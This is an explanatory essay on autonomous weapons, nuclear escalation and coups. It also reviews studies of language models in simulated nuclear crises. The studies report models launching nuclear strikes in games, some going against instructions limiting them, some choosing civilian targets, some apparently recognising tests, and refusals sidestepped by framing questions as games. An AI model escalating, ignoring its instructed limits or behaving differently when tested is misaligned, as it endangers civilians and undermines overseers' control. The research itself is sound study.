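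Officials and analysts in Russia and China generally don't see inadvertent escalation as a serious risk. Acton and his co-authors think this makes such escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the possibility won't prepare for it and will assume the worst about ambiguous events. This is plausible, although it awkwardly treats disbelief in the danger as further evidence for it.

### Fear of losing the ability to retaliate

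A country deters a nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because they are hard to find. Drones that can search for weeks without a crew could make them easier to find. A government that expects to lose its missiles has a reason to fire them first, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike sooner. Strategists call this *crisis instability*.

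A country's chance of losing all its submarines rises steeply as an enemy gets better at finding and destroying them. If the country has *n* submarines at sea and the enemy can destroy each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of losing all of them is *q*^*n*. With four submarines, that is about 6 percent when *q* is 50 percent and about 66 percent when *q* is 90 percent. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a new sensor that finds one submarine will probably find its sister ships too, so a leader who learns that the enemy has tracked one submarine might reasonably fear for the whole fleet.

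Acton doubts that the US could take away Russia's or China's ability to retaliate in the foreseeable future, but the fear of losing that ability may be enough to raise the risk of nuclear war. *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (Defense One, 2018) reports that experts convened by the research institute RAND concluded that better AI surveillance could convince countries that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Kimball expects loitering autonomous weapons to have a similar effect, and thinks states may respond by building more warheads and planning to fire earlier.

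Underwater drones are a particular worry because, even with no access to nuclear weapons, they could sink the submarines that carry an enemy's nuclear deterrent. In a conventional war, a navy has good reason to hunt enemy attack submarines because they threaten its ships. The enemy may be unable to tell whether its ballistic missile submarines are also targets. Acton and colleagues add that a navy might use underwater drones more aggressively than crewed submarines, since no crew would be at risk.

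### Ukraine's attack on the Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to hit Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, Ukraine's security service reportedly began planning more than 18 months in advance, and it smuggled about 150 of the drones into Russia. Agents hid them in wooden cabins on trucks, which unwitting Russian drivers parked near four air bases, one of them in Siberia. The cabin roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off. They hit Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers and A-50 radar planes.

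Estimates of the damage vary. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reported that Ukrainian officials claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) cited open-source estimates of at least 22 destroyed or damaged. Gough (2025), in *Beyond borders, Below Thresholds*, put the number hit at around 15 and noted that an inflated damage report could itself create pressure to escalate if influential people believed it.

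The drones were semi-autonomous at most, because people chose which aircraft to attack. Pilots in Ukraine controlled them through Russia's own mobile phone network, and an open-source autopilot kept them stable when the signal lagged. CSIS thinks image-recognition software probably helped with aiming, but CEPA found no direct evidence of this. Drones that found their own targets would not have needed the phone network, which Russia could have shut off.

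Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, though it had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. The doctrine that Russia revised in late 2024, quoted in USCC's *The Kremlin’s Nuclear Rhetoric Failed*, also lists a massive launch of aircraft, missiles and drones that cross its border as a possible trigger. The Ukrainian drones took off inside Russia, so that clause didn't clearly cover them. Still, few people would have predicted before the war that a country could burn a row of nuclear-capable bombers without provoking a much larger crisis.

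Mark Massa, who works on nuclear forces at the Atlantic Council, took the episode as evidence that analysts exaggerate the risk of escalation from conventional attacks on nuclear forces. He said the usual reasoning looks convincing but is "empirically unsupported". He made an exception for attacks that destroy a large part of a country's arsenal.

There are good reasons not to generalize from the bombers, though. They make up only 12 to 13 percent of Russia's nuclear delivery vehicles, and Russia had been using them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine (Starchak, *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, 2025). Land-based and submarine missiles form the core of the deterrent (Meduza, *Untangling Operation Spiderweb*, 2025). Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* argues that destroying even one missile submarine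 in dock would cross a much more serious threshold.

Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear first strike, even if it made them furious. The misunderstanding central to Acton's scenarios could not arise, though it might have if the same drones had been American or Chinese.

A single case of restraint is weak evidence for choosing between moderate estimates of the risk. Restraint was the likely outcome whether the chance of a nuclear response was 10 percent or 1 percent, and it was only about 1.1 times as likely at 1 percent (0.99 divided by 0.90). But the episode is strong evidence against the idea that any attack on nuclear forces leads almost automatically to nuclear war.

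The attack may even have made a later disaster more likely. Gough fears that Ukraine will conclude that it can also attack missile bases and submarines without crossing a Russian red line. At a forecasting workshop in February 2025, about 15 experts estimated a 23 percent chance that Ukraine would deliberately damage a Russian ballistic missile or nuclear-capable launch platform by the end of 2026, which arguably happened less than four months later.

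### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, worries that two autonomous forces could start a *flash war* when they meet. The analogy is with the stock market, where trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that battlefields have nothing like the mechanisms that now stop those crashes.

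The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share indices were already down more than 4 percent when a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Other programs reacted to the selling and to one another, and the indices fell a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes before rebounding, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) by the US futures regulator, the CFTC, and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which prices stabilized, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Regulators later added five-minute halts for any stock that moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

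A military version might go as follows:

1. Two navies send autonomous boats and aircraft into the same disputed waters, with orders to return fire.
2. One drone mistakes a sharp turn or a radar signal for an attack, and shoots.
3. The other side's drones fire back within seconds and pass the target to their neighbours, which join in.
4. When the first reports reach the two capitals, each side has lost dozens of craft, and neither knows whether the other gave an order.
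5. The leaders assume that it did, and attack bases or crewed ships.

The stock market is a good analogy for the third step. Each program can work as designed and still cause a disaster when it interacts with a rival's program, and nobody can test for this because both sides keep their software secret. The markets also had an exchange that could stop everyone at once, whereas nobody has the authority to pause two navies, even for five seconds.

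But the analogy overstates the speed of physical combat. A trading computer can place an order in microseconds, whereas a boat has to cross the water and will run out of ammunition. Scharre accepts this. In a summary of a later interview with him, Rodriguez contrasts physical warfare, which logistics slow down, with cyberwarfare, which already moves at machine speed. A flash war therefore seems most likely in cyberspace or in missile defence. A clash of drone boats would probably take minutes or hours, which is still too fast for careful diplomacy. It could turn nuclear only through a human decision, perhaps prompted by an attack on entangled forces.

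A war fought with autonomous weapons may be harder to stop than to start. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that people will probably have to suffer and die before it is politically possible to end a war, so destroying machines alone may not bring either side to negotiate. Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the organizers of a tabletop game about US and Chinese uncrewed craft in the Pacific afterward urged Washington to lead on rules to prevent collisions and escalation.

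### The RAND war game

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND tested similar ideas in a war game, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). They set it in a future where China dominates East Asia while the US, Japan and South Korea try to balance it, and every side has AI and autonomous weapons. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that they wanted to know whether events can escalate at machine speed if militaries make decisions that fast.

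An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves in a wargame between China and the US and Japan. The US and Japan held exercises near disputed islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, partly to show resolve. China's decision-making AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When that failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. The US and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at their fleet, the fleet withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. Nobody used nuclear weapons, but the American players said they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

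RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but judging from the list of moves, other things seem to have mattered at least as much. None of the turning points looks like a split-second exchange. The American players couldn't work out what the lone destroyer meant, China may have thought that sinking empty ships carried little risk, and people then decided to sink a crewed submarine. Wong remembered the first deaths as the moment the game changed.

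In the proposal's favor, RAND also judged escalation less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can hold back and the loss of a drone leaves no deaths to avenge. It judged escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. In the game, the US and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement and China to the more dangerous one. But the US and Japan also lost the initiative, which is one reason a commander might abandon the safer arrangement.

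The game was exploratory and had no comparison version without autonomous weapons, so it can't show that autonomy caused the escalation. In 2023, CSIS ran better-controlled, randomized crisis games in which players faced rivals with different levels of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on the players' strategies. That experiment tested uncertainty about a rival's technology, not clashes between machines, so it doesn't refute Scharre. A separate RAND study for the US Air Force concluded that individual technologies usually contribute to failures of deterrence without being the main cause, and that several technologies together are a greater concern.

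### Mass killing without nuclear weapons

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In it, a salesman shows off palm-sized drones that recognize faces and carry a few grams of explosive. He claims $25 million would buy enough of them to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder politicians and student activists.

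The argument behind the film is that autonomous weapons are *scalable*. They need no supervision after launch, so one person can launch as many as they can buy and transport. Killing a million people with rifles, by contrast, requires recruiting, feeding and commanding a very large number of gunmen, and piloted drones don't change this much because each attack keeps a crew busy. Russell therefore considers autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction, even though each one is small. They would also leave buildings intact and could pick out victims by category, which might make them more tempting to use than a nuclear bomb.

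Scharre replied the following month that the film assumed there would be no defences against the drones. He wrote that governments were already working on ways to jam, shoot down or ensnare small drones, and that cheap defences such as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He added that the scenario required governments to mass-produce the drones for slaughter and then lose control of them, and terrorists to coordinate a very large attack. Russell and three co-authors responded in January 2018 that they and many other experts still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction.

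CSIS puts the cost of the drones in the 2025 bomber attack at $600 to $1,000 each. Suppose one in ten autonomous drones at that price kills one person. Killing 100,000 people would take a million drones and cost up to $1 billion, which many states could afford. Ukraine already uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Killing 100 million people would take a billion drones and cost up to $1 trillion, not counting trucks, launchers or fuel. The film's price would be much lower. If half a city means 500,000 people, $25 million comes to $50 per victim, assuming no drone misses.

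The bomber attack supports both men's arguments. Russian air defences failed to stop cheap drones that took off close to their targets, and nobody had built proper shelters for the planes. People on a city street would be even less protected. But a national intelligence service reportedly needed a year and a half to plan the attack and get about 150 drones into position. A terrorist group would struggle to hide a million drones. A government wouldn't need to hide them if it was attacking its own population or a city it had already surrounded.

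Russell therefore seems right that autonomous weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear attack on a city. Killing 100 million people would be much harder and would probably require a major industrial power, years of production and victims who failed to adapt. The second premise is stronger against this danger than against nuclear escalation.

### Seizing power without soldiers

Autonomous forces could also help a small group take over a state and keep it. A coup normally depends on soldiers willing to fire on their own side, whereas a drone will attack whatever target the people controlling its software choose. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed soon afterwards.

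Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a stronger version of this argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They think a small group controlling such systems might dominate the world. Grey and Segerie include a permanent totalitarian regime among the worst possible outcomes of advanced AI.

Today's autonomous weapons are far from enough to carry out a coup. They can kill people in a building, but they can't run a ministry, and they depend on mechanics, factories and electricity, so many people could still sabotage the plan. The threat will grow if machines take over more of that work, and software limits offer little protection when the conspirators are the ones who set them. A coup might kill too few people to meet a definition of catastrophe based on deaths, but permanent tyranny over a large part of the world could well count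 as comparably bad.

### What autonomy adds

People can do all these things with ordinary weapons. Human pilots attacked the Russian bombers. In Rwanda in 1994, killers who relied heavily on machetes murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. Generals staged coups long before they had computers. But autonomy adds to these risks in a few specific ways.

Autonomy makes some fighting faster, which leaves leaders less time to call each other, although the gain in speed may be modest outside cyberspace and missile defence. It also lets the same number of people carry out a larger attack. CSIS counts three to six people for each piloted drone, so 10,000 simultaneous attacks would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. With autonomous drones, the attacker needs only enough people to prepare and launch them.

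Autonomy also makes intentions harder to judge. If bombers attack a radar station, somebody almost certainly ordered it, but if an autonomous swarm does, the victim has to guess whether the swarm's owner ordered the attack, the software misidentified the target, or a third party hacked the swarm. This uncertainty could occasionally help, because two governments that want to avoid war can agree to call an attack a malfunction. But a government planning a real attack has a strong incentive to use the same excuse, so its enemies may stop believing it.

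Autonomous weapons replace people who can refuse orders, and this is probably the most important change. The Rwandan genocide needed an enormous number of participants, many of whom had to be persuaded or threatened. Each participant might leak the plan, delay it or refuse to take part. This check is unreliable because soldiers often obey terrible orders, but it has stopped coups and saved lives.

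Autonomous weapons may also make wars more frequent. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman et al., 2024) argues that replacing soldiers makes it politically easier to start a war and makes small clashes between major powers more likely. If uncrewed forces halved the danger of each clash but tripled the number of clashes, the total risk would rise by half.

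### How much the nuclear exclusion helps

A nuclear war could start because a machine launches without a human decision, or because a leader decides to launch during a conventional crisis. Denying autonomous weapons nuclear access can reduce the first risk to nearly zero. That risk is probably small already, since no government is known to have handed the decision to a computer, except possibly in some versions of Russia's Perimeter system. Denying access is therefore valuable mainly because it keeps this risk from growing.

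Denying autonomous weapons nuclear access can also help in conventional crises. A clash between drones, however fast, can't become a nuclear exchange until a human leader agrees, and that leader may wait or doubt the reports. How much this helps depends on what the leader knows and how much time is left. In the RAND game, it was people who chose to sink the submarine. The exclusion does nothing to prevent coups, attacks on warning radars, the hunt for missile submarines or mass killing with cheap drones.

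A more useful rule for several of these cases would keep autonomous weapons away from *other* countries' nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues suggested a modest version for the US and Russia. Before either side massed ships or aircraft carrying cruise missiles within range of the other's strategic targets, it would have to notify the other and explain why. States could extend this to drone carriers and underwater vehicles. But keeping autonomous weapons away from nuclear forces would mean giving up militarily useful attacks, and some states would refuse. The bombers that Ukraine destroyed, for example, were part of Russia's nuclear deterrent, but Russia was also using them to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities.

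## How AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may soon advise the staff of a leader who is deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that in 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft for Thunderforge, a project in which language models draft military plans and suggest courses of action. To find out what such models might recommend, researchers have run simulations in which the models lead imaginary countries or advise real ones.

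### Early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. One model played all eight countries in each run. Each day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. They ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

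Each action had an escalation score: −2 points for a peace offer, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for nonviolent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

Nuclear strikes were rare for every model except GPT-4-Base, where they made up about 7 percent of actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched any, and the rate for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat was 0.1 to 0.2 percent. GPT-4-Base's written justification for one attack mentioned that many countries have nuclear weapons and continued, "We have it! Let's use it." Safety training probably explains much of the difference, but GPT-4-Base was also worse at following instructions and received a shorter history of the game because it could handle less text.

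An experiment without people can't show whether the models were more warlike than people would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two by giving the same crisis to 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams, and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which simulated 80 games in each configuration. In the scenario, a US carrier group faces a crowd of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first recommend rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learn that the weapon has misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and plan what to do next.

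The game had 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. Teams of experts that chose to de-escalate in the first move still turned aggressive in the second 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 percent for the models.

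Lamparth's team also told some players that the AI weapon was accurate and others that it was not. This had no significant effect on the experts or on any model. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but ideally people writing rules for an autonomous weapon would care a great deal about how often it hits the wrong target.

### Payne's crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three much newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the US and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games with 329 turns in all. A turn went as follows:

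1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move.
2. It announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and privately chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.
3. The computer revealed both actions at once. Whichever side had escalated further gained territory, and fighting wore down both sides' forces.
4. Actions at the nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming up to three steps more severe. The rival couldn't tell that this was an accident.

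Payne counted tactical nuclear use by at least one side in 95 percent of the games and strategic nuclear threats in 76 percent. Full-scale nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Nuclear moves didn't work very well as threats, since the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

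GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical nuclear level 17 percent of the time and lost every game against a different model. When games ended at a fixed turn, it reached that level every time and won 75 percent. Payne suspects that its training created a preference for restraint, which gave way once restraint meant certain defeat. But the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations, such as a coming first strike or the overthrow of the government, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

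The true rate of nuclear use may be somewhat lower than 95 percent. That figure covers every action at or above a cutoff on the 30-point scale, and two actions above the cutoff are threats to attack cities, not attacks. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. An accident could also push a threat past the cutoff.

The simulation's rules rewarded escalation. The side that went further gained ground and faced no punishment from voters. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever strikes first "will likely survive and dominate", and in another that backing down would cause allies to defect. It's not so surprising that models with these instructions never made a concession. But the rules didn't force them to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the scenario about allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond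 announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August 2026 by a team from CSIS and Scale AI, tested models with single multiple-choice questions, with no opponent and no score to win. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate. The team turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models, and collected about 380,000 answers.

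In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The *nuclear-option rate* is the share of answers in which the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. It ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in 2 percent or more of its answers, and Claude never recommended it.

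Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

These results look far milder than Payne's, partly because they are rates per choice rather than per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice independently had a 1.9 percent chance of being nuclear use, which is Gemini's rate and the highest in the benchmark, about 45 percent of games would still include at least one nuclear strike (1 − (1 − 0.019)^31). A rate that seems low for a single piece of advice can therefore be alarming for a system that makes many decisions in a row. The rest of the gap presumably comes from Payne's rules, the more desperate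 briefings and the way the models provoked each other.

### One model, four results

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) went further in making nuclear use attractive. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt stressed winning and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested nine models in three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs for each combination.

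In English, launch rates ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.6 in two scenarios to 100 percent for several other models. Language also affected the rate, at least for models that did not always launch. When its country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. With the same English prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent when the model was told to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 percent when it was told to do so in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about the atomic bombings may have shaped what the model learned, though this is hard to check without the training data.

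GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Play a crisis game without a deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of games |
| Play a crisis game with a deadline | Reached that level in every game |
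| Make the last move of a game in which launching guarantees victory (in English) | Launched in every run |

GPT-5.2 seems to recommend a nuclear attack readily when someone describes the situation as a game that an attack would win, but rarely when asked for a judgement about a crisis. None of these numbers therefore measures the chance that it would start a nuclear war.

### Simple ways to reduce escalation

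If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, others should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested this in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, using the eight-country game that Rivera's team had built. They ran one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change in the calm scenario. Some changes lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Others added a few dozen words to the prompt.

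| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of how conflicts escalate | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for a plan that balances aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for thoughts on how to de-escalate before acting | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model about escalation did little, but making it write about de-escalation before each move cut violent actions by more than 80 percent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their argument has some merit, since anyone seriously using such a model would presumably write a more careful prompt than the default.

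The countries still escalated with the de-escalation prompt, but more slowly. Their average score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without the prompt. Zero nuclear strikes in ten simulations is also weak evidence of safety. If each simulation with the prompt had a 26 percent chance of a strike, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in ten (0.74^10). Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because a general might switch off a prompt that made the model peaceful but no longer useful.

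Changing the situation can help too. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 dilemmas, some about military escalation, in which two parties could do well by cooperating or badly by failing to. The models missed the best action for both sides together 39 percent of the time. Measures such as letting the parties communicate or bringing in a mediator improved the results by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best. In a real crisis, though, both governments would have to accept the mediator.

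### How far to trust the simulations

The lack of real stakes in these experiments may matter less for language models than for people, because a model in a command centre would also receive information about a real crisis as text. It would be a serious problem with human subjects, who might play a game recklessly but act very differently with their own families in danger. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and if so, a real crisis wouldn't make them feel it.

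A model might still behave differently if it recognized that it was being tested. Rivera's team told the models that their actions had real consequences. Cobben and colleagues searched the written reasoning of ten models and found signs in only 0.34 percent of cases that a model had recognized a test and changed its behaviour to pass it. But a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Unlike Rivera's team, Touchent presented the task as a game, because several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike. The launch rates therefore partly reflect how models play board games. They also suggest that a refusal is a weak barrier, since an officer could reword the question too.

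Fixed menus of options also keep models from proposing alternatives that a real adviser could suggest, such as calling the other side, consulting allies or waiting for better intelligence. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. In those answers they usually proposed a mixture of the listed options, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, so the menu probably distorted the details more than the overall level of aggression. The menu mattered more in arms control, where models rejected the choice between cooperating and not cooperating in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperation with conditions each time.

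Few of the studies have a human baseline. Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team tested no people on the same tasks, and it is quite possible that human players would also use nuclear weapons in a game that rewards it. Lamparth and colleagues claimed only that models *can* be significantly more aggressive than experts, although Payne cites them as showing that the models were. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote an imaginary debate among team members before choosing, their choices became more aggressive and closer to those of the real experts. GPT-4o's choices became more aggressive than the experts'. A model can therefore look more or less aggressive than people depending on how much imaginary conversation the researchers ask for.

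Finally, these results matter for software further up the chain of command, which suggests plans, assigns targets and may one day give drones their orders. They don't show how often a drone will hit the wrong target, because the software that steers it isn't a language model. That software recognizes objects such as fuel tanks, but it doesn't reason about deterrence and can't decide to start a war.

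### Advisers, commanders and instructed limits

Recent models seem unlikely to advise a president to launch unless the question pushes them toward it. Their inconsistency is a bigger worry. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer for only 43 percent of the prompts. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation, so it would help to ask many times and show the official the spread of answers. Lowering the model's temperature setting would make the answers more repeatable, but not necessarily wiser. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

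The models' advice also varied by country, with an average nuclear-option rate of 31 percent when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the US. The difference may be partly correct, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But if American planners used such a model to predict North Korea's actions, they couldn't easily tell whether it was describing North Korean policy or repeating a stereotype. Advice also differs between models. In one dilemma from Cobben and colleagues, a defence minister must decide whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment without knowing what a rival will do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

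The evidence is more troubling for models in command of conventional forces. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose military actions in 90 simulated crises across three regions. All three selected some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose strikes with higher expected civilian deaths as a crisis went on, averaging 16.5 per strike in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. These were commercial models, and military versions might do better. The experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether the models did worse than human officers would. But a commander that sometimes picks civilian targets fails the standard of being lawful in each attack, and denying it nuclear weapons would not prevent those strikes.

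Instructions that set limits help, as the de-escalation prompt showed, but a model has to balance them against its other instructions. Lamparth's team added three presidential priorities to the briefing, in this order: protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose the option of holding fire unless fired upon. Perhaps the models gave the first priority more weight than the third, in keeping with the order. In other simulations, some models went against their instructions and chose nuclear strikes, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

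An instruction can therefore make a bad choice rarer, which may be enough when a careful person checks the model's suggestions. But where a single failure could destroy a city, hardware or separate software outside the model has to block forbidden actions, whatever the model recommends.

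## How programmed safeguards work

Some weapon safeguards are older than computers. A 1907 treaty required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. The proposal's third premise is that modern versions of such limits can express what matters and keep errors rare enough to tolerate.

The best argument for programmed safeguards is that they only have to confine the weapon to attacks a person could reasonably approve in advance, which doesn't require encoding the law of war. For example, an order might allow the weapon to hit only radar trucks, in one area, for half an hour. These limits are much narrower than any the law requires, and a computer can check most of them.

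### Kinds of safeguard

The most important limit is usually on what the weapon may attack. Engineers write a target profile, a description that sensors can match, such as the shape of a tank or the signal of a certain radar. This works only if the sensors are good and nothing civilian fits the profile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that a merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of an enemy submarine, but that a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will probably also match the trucks of fleeing civilians.

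*Limits on area and time* depend on reliable positioning and a clock. They work best together, because both affect how much a commander has to know before launch. Suppose the weapon may attack within 5 km of a set point, and civilian cars nearby travel at 40 km/h. If the time limit is half an hour, a car can cover 20 km before it expires, so the commander needs to know about traffic up to 25 km from the point, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. With a limit of five minutes, the area is only about 220 square kilometres.

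*A limit on the number of attacks* needs only an accurate count, so it caps the damage even if the software misidentifies every target. Counting is trivial for a munition that destroys itself on its first target. Drones in a swarm must either share a count by radio or each have their own quota. The 2008 treaty against cluster munitions uses a similar idea by exempting weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to find and hit a single object.

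Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when communications fail. It could fly home, circle until the link returns, disarm itself or continue its mission. Software can detect a lost link by the absence of a regular signal, but it can't easily determine whether the cause is a hill, a broken antenna or a jammer. Disarming is the safest choice for civilians, but it lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming it, which many autonomous weapons are designed to prevent.

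An abort command works only if the communications link is working and an operator notices the problem in time. Where supervision isn't feasible, the ICRC wants weapons to destroy or neutralize themselves, with a backup that makes them inoperable, such as a battery that runs down. These mechanisms can be very dependable because a timer or battery works without information about the battlefield, but they don't prevent mistakes earlier in the mission.

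*Protection against tampering* keeps the other safeguards in place. For example, a weapon's computer can run only software that authorized officials have cryptographically signed. This can stop a thief or a hacker from changing the software, but the government that owns the weapon can still sign a new version with looser limits.

Finally, *a separate monitor* can sit between the main software and the weapon and block attacks. It can be much simpler than the main software, and therefore easier to test, but it needs its own source of information. If the main software picks a wrong target in one attack out of 100, and the monitor misses one in 50 of those mistakes, only one attack in 5,000 goes wrong. But if both programs rely on the same misleading camera image, the monitor may catch almost none of these mistakes.

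### The ethical governor

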